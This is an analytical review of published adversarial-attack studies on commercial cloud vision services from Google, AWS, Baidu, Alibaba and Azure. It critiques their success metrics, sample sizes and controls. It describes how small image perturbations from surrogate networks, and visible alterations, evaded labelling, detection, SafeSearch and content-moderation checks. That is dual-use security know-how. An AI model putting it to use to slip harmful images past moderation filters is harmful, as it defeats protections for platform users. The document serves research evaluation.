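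Services also return general labels alongside specific ones. AWS's documentation gives the example of a tulip, which might get the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip" with the same confidence. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent the 5,000 COCO validation images to the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One service, which they don't identify, had several labels tied for first place on 82% of the images. All three services shared a top label on fewer than 5% of the images.

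Top-1 accuracy, the usual laboratory measure, counts an answer as correct only if the true label has the highest score. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can misjudge a cloud service. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three are right, but the ImageNet label is "baseball", so top-1 accuracy counts an error even before an attack. If a perturbation then lowered the first two scores to 70%, "baseball" would come first, and the attack would appear to have improved the service's accuracy.

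Studies of cloud services define success differently. Suppose a service labels a clean photograph "cat", "tabby cat" and "mammal", in that order, and the perturbed version "mammal", "cat" and "tabby cat". *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) counts any change of the top label as a success, so this attack succeeds. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) aims to remove all three original top labels, so the same attack fails. The attack probably also fails under the rule in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), which ignores a switch between similar labels, such as from tabby to Persian cat.

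### The clean output as the truth

One way around the mismatch in labels is to treat the service's output on the clean image as the truth, as Lu and colleagues did in their ImageNet tests and on Google Cloud Vision. The score after the attack then measures how much the output changed, not how often it is right.

Suppose a service labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack changes the top label of 50. The relative accuracy is 50%. If the 20 original errors are all among the unchanged labels, the true accuracy is 30%. If they are all among the changed labels and the new labels for those images are right, it is 70%. Both figures assume that every correct label that changed became wrong, which would be false if, for example, a label changed from "sports" to "baseball" and both were correct.

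The same thing happens with bounding boxes. If a photograph shows five people and the service finds three, the evaluation uses only those three as ground truth. If the service then finds all five in the perturbed image, the two extra boxes count as false detections.

Harmless changes to an image can also change the output. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that rotating a photograph far enough made the labels less appropriate. A changed label therefore doesn't prove that the perturbation's pattern caused the change, so the random-noise control matters here too.

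### Updates and fees

Companies also replace the networks behind their services. Cummaudo and colleagues tested three services over 11 months and found that one changed its top label on 5.85% of the COCO images, and that the providers did not tell developers about such changes. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of commercial services between 2020 and 2022. On COCO, the accuracy of a smaller service, Everypixel, fell by more than 20%, while Microsoft's rose by 10% and Google's by 1%.

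Google announces model updates in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, which list new label models in 2020 and 2024 and a new object localisation model in 2023. In the latest updates, customers can try the new model for 90 days before it becomes the default, and can still use the old one for another 90 days. After that, outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on the old model. An update can also change only the vocabulary, as in February 2020, when Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person". A researcher who sent the clean images before that change and the perturbed ones after it could have mistaken the new wording for a successful attack.

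Fees are one reason many tests are small. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* used 50 images and Lu and colleagues used 100 per task, and both cite the cost. A 50% success rate measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But fees add up mainly for attacks that send many queries per image. Chen, Jin and colleagues give Google's price for image labelling as 15 dollars per 10,000 images, so testing 100 finished images would cost 15 cents.

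### The largest test

Mao and colleagues tested four services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. The first task was to identify the object in an image from one of ten ImageNet classes, and the second was to classify a person in a photograph as male or female. The second task excluded Google Cloud Vision because it doesn't offer gender classification.

For each task, Mao and colleagues perturbed 200 images in 180 different settings, for a total of 36,000 perturbed images. Each setting combines one of nine attacks with a surrogate. Eighteen of the surrogates were ResNets, one for each combination of depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), pretraining (with or without ImageNet) and training data (plain, augmented with altered copies, or supplemented with perturbed images). These account for 162 settings. The other 18 presumably come from running all nine attacks on one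 VGG-16 and one Inception-v3.

The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 out of 255. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some noise is visible at this size and call the experiment a stress test. But none of the attacks used momentum or random resizing, and the surrogate models for objects were trained on only about 4,000 images across ten classes. More recent attacks might do better even with a smaller budget.

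### Adapted success rates

To compare a service's answer with an ImageNet class c, Mao and colleagues looked through the service's responses to clean images of that class and picked out the acceptable labels. These form a set M_c for each class and service. They also ignored labels with a score below a threshold σ, which they set to 50% for Google and AWS and to 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, because the latter two give low scores to many of their labels. If P is the list of labels l and scores s that a service returns, then

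c matches P if some (l, s) in P has l ∈ M_c and s > σ

The study uses two success rates. Here c_o is the original class, and c_t is the wrong class that the surrogate assigns to the perturbed image:

misclassification rate = (images for which c_o does not match P) / (images sent)

matching rate = (images for which c_t matches P) / (images sent)

The first rate measures untargeted success and the second measures targeted success. An image can count towards both rates, only one, or neither. In the next table, the original class is "baseball" and the acceptable labels are "baseball" and "sports". The surrogate's wrong class is "piano", and the threshold is 50%.

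| Response to the perturbed image | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sports 92%, sphere 87%, baseball 79% | No | No |
| Sports 88%, piano 61% | No | Yes |
| Food 80%, baseball 42% | Yes | No |
| Piano 70%, furniture 66% | Yes | Yes |

The gender task has only two classes, so the two rates are equal. Mao and colleagues instead report errors separately for men and women.

The sets of acceptable labels depend on human judgement. Omitting a valid label makes the misclassification rate too high, and including an overly broad one makes it too low. For example, the list for "baseball" included "sports", so an attack that made a service answer "sports" and "tennis" would count as a failed attack. The rates also include images that the service would have misclassified without an attack, because Mao and colleagues did not subtract those errors.

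### Success rates on the four services

The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, over all settings with a ResNet surrogate. An attacker who picked one of these settings at random could expect to succeed at about these rates.

| Service | Objects: misclassification rate | Objects: matching rate | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
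| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the services, since each service has its own label sets and two different thresholds are in use. A lower threshold makes it easier for the correct label to remain in the output after an attack.

They also conclude that targeted attacks can transfer to real services, contrary to an earlier laboratory finding that these almost never transfer. Their evidence is that the matching rates are significantly above zero. But the rate for clean images may also be above zero, because a photograph can show several things and some acceptable labels are broad. On Alibaba's service, the matching rate exceeds the misclassification rate, so in at least 3.3% of cases the service returned a label that matched the target class while still recognising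 the original object. Without a matching rate for clean images, the evidence for targeted transfer is weak.

### Single-step attacks and the size of the perturbation

The choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of ResNet. In the object task, differences between services explained 65% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack algorithm explained another 24%. Pretraining and training data added only 1%, and depth added almost nothing.

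The next table gives average rates across the four services, calculated from the published regression results. LLC pushes the image towards the class the surrogate scores as least likely, and Step-LLC does so in a single step. CW2 and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. The last row is a separate test with random noise.

| Attack | Type | Misclassification rate (%) | Matching rate (%) |
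|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | Single step | 21.7 | 5.7 |
| FGSM | Single step | 21.2 | 8.8 |
| PGD | Iterative | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| LLC | Iterative | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| CW2 | Iterative, smallest perturbation | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepFool | Iterative, smallest perturbation | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Random noise | No gradient | 29.4 | – |

The single-step attacks cause more misclassifications than their iterative versions. FGSM also beat PGD in the gender task, by 3.6 points for women and 2.3 for men. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study with the same ranking, and FGSM also transferred better than I-FGSM in the classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The PGD that Mao and colleagues used is I-FGSM, because they removed its random start.

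They suggest that iterative attacks rely too much on details of the surrogate, and that the gradient at the clean image is probably what transfers best. Their own results on perturbation size point to a simpler explanation. Unlike the L-infinity size, the L2 size of a perturbation takes all n values into account:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Dividing a perturbation's L2 size by √n, where n is the number of pixel values, gives the root-mean-square change. FGSM uses more of the budget than PGD, so its perturbations have a larger L2 size under the same L-infinity limit. Across the attacks, Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between L2 size and misclassification rate. The correlation for L-infinity size was at most 0.41, and it fell to slightly below zero when they controlled for L2 size.

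A further experiment tested the effect of perturbation size directly, using noise that randomly added or subtracted the full budget at every pixel value. New noise was drawn until it fooled the surrogate or 1,000 attempts had been made. This noise has about the same L2 size as an FGSM perturbation but uses no gradient. It caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS.

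All four rates are well above the averages for the real attacks. The noise even beats FGSM on average, though the size of that lead is uncertain because the paper doesn't say which surrogates this test used. The test supports the conclusion that L2 size matters more than L-infinity size. It also suggests that much of FGSM's success at this budget comes from the size of its perturbation and that the gradient contributes little. FGSM's lead over PGD may therefore come more from size than from the number of steps. Testing this would require comparing the two at equal L2 size.

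### Which surrogate to use

An earlier laboratory study found that perturbations from VGG networks transfer widely, while those from most other networks work only within their own family. Mao and colleagues found no surrogate architecture that was best across the attacks on cloud services, but their separate results for VGG networks suggest that the choice still matters for some attacks. FGSM had an average misclassification rate of about 31% with VGG surrogates, compared with roughly 20% for pretrained ResNets with the same kind of training data.

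Deeper surrogates were not consistently better or worse in this study, whereas another laboratory study had concluded that simpler surrogates are better. Attacks built on VGG-16 had a misclassification rate 7.8 percentage points higher than those built on VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. With ResNet surrogates, depth made no difference in the object task, but ResNet-50 did about two points worse than ResNet-18 in the gender task. The VGG result appears to come from a single network at each depth, so VGG-16's lead could be due to that network's particular weights. Training several copies at each depth would test this.

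Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate for objects by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that similarity between surrogate and target is hard to define, since greater similarity should improve both rates.

They also found that perturbations worked better on images the surrogate already misclassified when clean. Such images are probably harder for the services too, so some of this advantage may come from errors the services would have made anyway.

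### What this says about detectors

Both tasks in this study assign labels to a whole image. The services returned no boxes or masks for scoring, so the success rates don't directly measure how well the attacks work on detection or segmentation. They show that altered images can change a service's output even when the attacker knows nothing about its network or preprocessing. A detection service could be vulnerable in the same way, especially if it shares a backbone with the company's labelling service, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

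The measured effect of an attack could differ a lot depending on whether one counts labels or objects. If an image shows five dogs and an attack hides four of them, the label "dog" is still correct and the misclassification rate doesn't change, although the detector has lost 80% of the objects. One could measure this loss by extending the matching rule to require that each box also overlap the original one by a set IoU. Even then, a missing box wouldn't always mean a missed object, because AWS returns boxes only for common object labels.

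The ranking of attacks may not carry over either. In the segmentation tests by He and colleagues, PGD transferred better than FGSM to DeepLabv3+, even though its perturbation was much smaller.

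## Published results against cloud vision services

Most published tests on cloud vision services check only whether an attack changes the labels. Lu and colleagues also scored bounding boxes when they tested dispersion reduction (DR) on Google Cloud Vision. DR perturbs an image so that the values in one of the surrogate model's feature maps become more uniform. Their results are the main published evidence of how small perturbations affect a commercial object detector.

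### Four Google services

Lu and colleagues tested attacks on Google's object detection, image labeling, text recognition and SafeSearch, which rates how likely an image is to contain explicit content. They used 100 images per task, taken from ImageNet for labels and objects, COCO-Text (photographs that contain writing) for text, and a collection of pornographic images for SafeSearch. The surrogates were VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the perturbation budget was 16, and no attack used feedback from Google.

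Google's output on the clean images is the ground truth, so every score is 100 before the attack. The object score is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the label score is the share of images that keep their top label. The SafeSearch score is the share of images that the service still rates as likely or very likely to be adult content. Text has separate scores for the average precision of the boxes around the writing and the share of words read correctly.

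| Surrogate | Attack | Objects | Labels | SafeSearch | Text boxes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 42.6 | 41 | 62 | 38.2 | 15.9 |
| VGG-16 | DIM | 36.5 | 39 | 57 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
| VGG-16 | DR | 32.9 | 23 | 35 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-152 | MI-FGSM | 41.0 | 37 | 61 | 40.4 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-152 | DIM | 46.7 | 49 | 60 | 34.2 | 15.1 |
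| ResNet-152 | DR | 33.3 | 25 | 31 | 34.6 | 9.5 |

DR does the most damage in every case except text boxes with ResNet-152, where DIM does slightly more. The published table's "baseline" row, which gives 73.2 for object detection, lists the best results of other systems for reference, not Google's scores before the attack.

### How firm the lead in object detection is

On object detection, DR leads the better baseline by 3.6 points with VGG-16 and by 7.7 with ResNet-152. The paper gives no error margins. If mAP behaved like a success rate over 100 images, a score of 32.9 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Comparing the attacks image by image would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between them, but the paper reports only totals.

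Comparing the two baselines also gives a rough idea of the noise in the scores. DIM does better than MI-FGSM by 6.1 points with VGG-16 but worse by 5.7 with ResNet-152. When Lu and colleagues attacked five open detectors with the same two surrogates and the same number of steps, DIM did better every time. The reversal on Google may be due to the service, but if it is due to chance, then chance can change a score by more than DR's lead with VGG-16.

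The baselines ran for only 20 steps, although they were much stronger against the open detectors with 100 larger steps. The table shows the average of the five detectors' scores on ImageNet images, again treating the output on the clean image as the ground truth. It also repeats the Google scores for comparison.

| Surrogate | Attack | Open detectors, 20 steps | Open detectors, 100 steps | Google |
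|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 12.8 | 6.4 | 42.6 |
| VGG-16 | DIM | 10.9 | 6.8 | 36.5 |
| VGG-16 | DR | – | 5.5 | 32.9 |
| ResNet-152 | MI-FGSM | 18.2 | 11.3 | 41.0 |
| ResNet-152 | DIM | 12.6 | 9.4 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-152 | DR | – | 7.0 | 33.3 |

With VGG-16, the longer run closes about three quarters of the gap between DIM and DR. A similar effect on Google would reduce DR's lead there to about one point.

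The paper doesn't state how many steps DR took in the Google test. DR used the Adam optimiser, whose step size is roughly limited by the learning rate, here 0.05. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, DR needed at least 320 steps to use the whole perturbation budget, but if they ran from 0 to 1, two steps were enough. DR may therefore have used far more computation than the baselines, or less.

Google's detector was also more resistant than the open ones. Under DR from VGG-16, it kept about a third of its score, while YOLOv3, the best of the five, kept 17%. Part of this gap might come from scoring, because the paper doesn't give the IoU threshold for the open detectors, and a stricter one would lower their scores. The service's training data, preprocessing or network design could also explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell which.

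There was no random-noise control, so we can't tell how much of the damage to object detection noise alone would have caused, though the damage is large enough that noise probably doesn't account for all of it. There is good evidence that small perturbations from an ordinary classifier could badly disrupt Google's detector at the time, but the evidence that DR was the best way to do this is weak.

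### The date of the test and the choice of layer

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) had already published the same cloud results in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, so the test dates from 2019 or earlier. Google introduced a new object localisation model in 2023, and these scores don't show how the current service would perform.

The 2019 version also explains how Jia and colleagues picked a layer to attack without querying Google. They attacked a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of each surrogate and tested the images on open classifiers and detectors. The table shows the targets' performance on the images made with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, as accuracy in per cent for the two classifiers and mAP for the two detectors.

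| Layer attacked | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 53.7 | 63.1 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Middle | 25.8 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Deep | 28.4 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 38.5 |

The dispersion reduction (DR) attacks on all four Google services used the middle layer. With ResNet-152, that layer worked best against both classifiers, but the deep layer worked better against both detectors. DR from ResNet-152 might therefore have done more damage to Google's object detector with a different layer. With VGG-16, the middle layer worked best against both detectors.

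### Labels, text and explicit content

DR's lead is clearest on SafeSearch, where it beats the better baseline by 22 points with VGG-16 and 29 with ResNet-152. On labels, it leads by 16 points with VGG-16 and 12 with ResNet-152. The difference between two independent rates over 100 images would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which every lead except the 12-point one exceeds.

The text results look the most dramatic. Google read at most 17.4% of the words under every attack, even though the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers, which aren't trained to read. But the surrogates work on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the paper doesn't say at what size the clean images went to Google. If those were larger, shrinking the photographs could have made small writing illegible without any attack. This wouldn't explain DR's lead over the other attacks, which presumably used images of the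 same size.

Jia and colleagues report an average advantage of 11%. Their mean lead over the better baseline is 11.6 points across all ten comparisons, but only 5.7 points for object detection alone. Most of the average advantage comes from the other services, especially SafeSearch.

### Attentional Feature Erase

*Attentional Feature Erase* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to DR designed for cloud services. It lowers the high values in several intermediate feature maps, whereas DR flattens one layer. The attack computes an attention map for each layer and uses these maps to combine the layers' gradients. OSFD (Ding and colleagues) also suppresses high feature values.

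Cheng and colleagues report that their attack is more effective and transfers better than the best earlier methods on Google Cloud Vision, ImageNet, VOC and COCO. The abstract gives no figures for the gain. Lu worked on both this attack and DR, so the result is not an independent check of the earlier cloud test.

### Content moderation at five providers

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, studied services from Google, AWS, Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Alibaba. The "detectors" in the title are content moderation services, which look for violence, pornography or politicians in an image. These services return a verdict for the whole image, sometimes with a score, and the study doesn't measure bounding box accuracy.

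Altered images evaded the moderation services of all five companies, though success rates varied widely by company and kind of content. Li and colleagues counted a success only if the verdict changed completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" did not count. They informed the companies, which acknowledged the reports, but only a new test would show whether the companies fixed the weakness.

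The services also missed many images before anyone altered them. Azure flagged 54 of 100 pornographic images, and Google flagged 30 of 100 violent ones. A study that tested attacks on all the images would have counted these misses as successful attacks.

The study provides little evidence about transfer, because the researchers did not compute perturbations on a surrogate. Many of the alterations were also plainly visible. The study's success rates therefore can't be compared with the SafeSearch results for DR, which were obtained with a fixed perturbation budget and no feedback from the service.

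### Untargeted tests of Google's label service

Tests of Google's label service are more common, and some use larger samples. *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16 and a ResNet-50 surrogate. An attack counted as successful if Google's top label changed.

Their method makes the surrogate less dependent on an image's style, meaning its colours, textures and lighting. It inserts an extra layer that changes the mean and spread of each channel of a feature map. A feature value f becomes

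f′ = σ · (f − m) / s + μ

where m and s are the channel's own mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are new ones. With m = 2 and s = 1, a value of 4 lies two standard deviations above the mean. If the new values are μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it becomes 2, which is still two standard deviations above the mean. The pattern of high and low values survives, but its overall level and contrast change.

StyLess creates the new values by mixing those of the image with those of another picture and scaling them at random. At every step, it creates ten such versions of the surrogate, keeps only those that still classify the image correctly, and adds their gradients to that of the original network. Liang and Xiao found that ordinary attacks raise the loss of the original network much faster than that of the altered versions. They take this as a sign that the attacks rely on features other networks may not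 share.

Adding StyLess to a combination of older attacks raised the success rate on Google from 75.6% to 85.2%. With 1,000 images, sampling error can't explain a gain of 9.6 points. But StyLess computes about eleven times as many gradients per step as the attack it builds on. The baseline did not get this extra computation, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from changing the style.

In the laboratory, the older combination fooled each of six ordinary classifiers more than 96% of the time, so Google's service was considerably harder to fool. Its results were closer to those of the adversarially trained classifier that was hardest to fool in the study, with success rates of 77.8% without StyLess and 84.5% with it. Differences in training data or preprocessing could have a similar effect to adversarial training, so the results don't show that Google trains its network against attacks.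 Google's rates also count any changed label, whether or not the new label is wrong.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports a higher success rate with a smaller budget. With 20 surrogates and a budget of 12, its attack changed the top label on 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. TREMBA, an earlier attack, needed eight in a similar test. Like EBAD, the attack uses the target's responses to tune the weights of its surrogates, so the 91% isn't a pure transfer rate. Its success rate on the first query would be comparable with StyLess's results, but the main results don't include that figure for Google.

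### Targeted tests of the same service

In the targeted tests, an attack succeeds if the chosen wrong class appears anywhere in the list of labels that Google returns. The researchers decide by hand which labels are close enough to the chosen class to count.

One such attack searches for perturbations in a flat region of the surrogate's loss. Before each update, it finds the small extra change to the image that would weaken the attack most, then updates the perturbation to work better despite that change. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, it succeeded on 342 of 500 images (68.4%), compared with 232 for its baseline.

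A 2025 attack is designed to spread features of the chosen object across the whole image, because different networks rely on different parts of an image to recognize an object. It attacks the whole image and, separately, nine random blocks of it. In a test on 100 images, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate of one existing attack from 26% to 47% and of another from 6% to 11%. The second gain could be due to chance, but the first is too large for that.

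Like StyLess, both attacks use more computation than the baselines they are compared with. The first computes about seven times as many gradients as its baseline and the second about ten times as many. A fair comparison on Google would give the baselines the same amount of computation.

### Why these rates do not form a ranking

The table lists the results on Google's label service. The DR row is for the VGG-16 surrogate, with the success rate calculated from the share of unchanged top labels.

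| Attack | Images | Budget | What counts as success | Success rate (%) | Best baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 100 | 16 | Top label changes | 77 | 61 |
| StyLess | 1,000 | 16 | Top label changes | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| Surrogate ensemble search | 100 | 12 | Top label changes on any query | 91 | – |
| Flat-region attack | 500 | 16 | Chosen class appears in the list | 68.4 | 46.4 |
| Attack on separate blocks | 100 | 16 | Chosen class appears in the list | 47 | 26 |

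The third row isn't directly comparable with the first two, because its test gave the attacker several attempts and used only images that Google had labelled correctly. The first two counted any change from Google's original answer. The surrogates range from one old network to an ensemble of 20.

The papers date from 2019 to 2025, and Google also changed its service in that time, introducing new label models in 2020 and 2024. A later attack may have been tested against a stronger network or just one with a different label vocabulary. The baselines differ by 14.6 points between the DR and StyLess tests, which is more than the 9.6 points that StyLess gained over its own baseline. Neither study ran both baselines, so it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the service.

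The two success rules can also give different results for the same image. If Google's service still ranks "dog" first for a photograph of a dog but adds "toucan" lower down, the image counts as a success for a targeted attack aimed at "toucan" but a failure for an untargeted attack.

An untargeted attack can also succeed just by reordering correct labels. This helps explain why the untargeted rates are so much higher than the average misclassification rate of 23.2% that Mao and colleagues found on Google with a stricter rule. They also used older attacks, so the gap doesn't come from the success rule alone.

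The tests in the table have no reported random-noise control on Google. Noise with a budget of about 25 caused a misclassification rate of 39.1% there under the stricter rule of Mao and colleagues. Noise within a budget of 16 would change the output less, but the looser rule would count more of the changes as successes. So some of the success in the untargeted tests probably doesn't depend on the perturbation's pattern. This is less of a problem for the targeted tests, because noise is unlikely to produce one particular wrong class.

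### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A provider can limit queries to make attacks that rely on feedback harder. Li and colleagues doubt this would help much, because many websites legitimately send a service many images in a short time. A limit strict enough to stop an attack that uses 2.9 queries per image would also stop ordinary customers, and a pure transfer attack needs only one query per image.

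A service could also return labels without scores. This would hinder the ensemble search, which needs scores to measure whether a new set of weights is closer to success. Li and colleagues point out that it would also make the output less useful to customers, who couldn't see the confidence of each label.

Hiding the scores wouldn't stop such attacks completely. In a laboratory test, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* tuned a series of targeted perturbations on VGG-19 and tried them in turn on six other classifiers that returned only a label. Nearly all the images eventually fooled five of the classifiers. The sixth, a vision transformer, was harder to fool, but the success rate still rose from 18% on the first attempt to 63%. Only one of the attack's 20 surrogates was a vision transformer, which may explain the lower success rate.

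### Services without a published test

The cloud services in these tests return labels, boxes, text or moderation verdicts, and none does semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Researchers may have had no segmentation services to attack, since the 2019 overview of the five providers by Li and colleagues lists only classifiers and detectors. The companies' offerings may have changed since then. The evidence on segmentation still comes from networks that researchers ran themselves.

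Newer object detection services are also largely untested. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well perturbations from a surrogate transfer to a commercial detection service. The 2025 attack on separate blocks was tested only on labels. The providers don't seem to publish robustness figures for small perturbations either.

Hosted multimodal models can sometimes answer a written request about an image with boxes or masks. There seem to be no published tests of whether attacks transfer to these outputs either. The results for SAM3 don't fill this gap, because the researchers used the model's weights to compute their perturbations.

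A test on a hosted multimodal model would need an extra control, because a model that generates its answer may return different boxes for the same image each time. Sending each clean image twice would show how much the output varies without an attack. If the second set of boxes had a relative mAP of 80 when scored against the first, and the score after an attack were 60, the attack would account for only about 20 of the 40 points lost.
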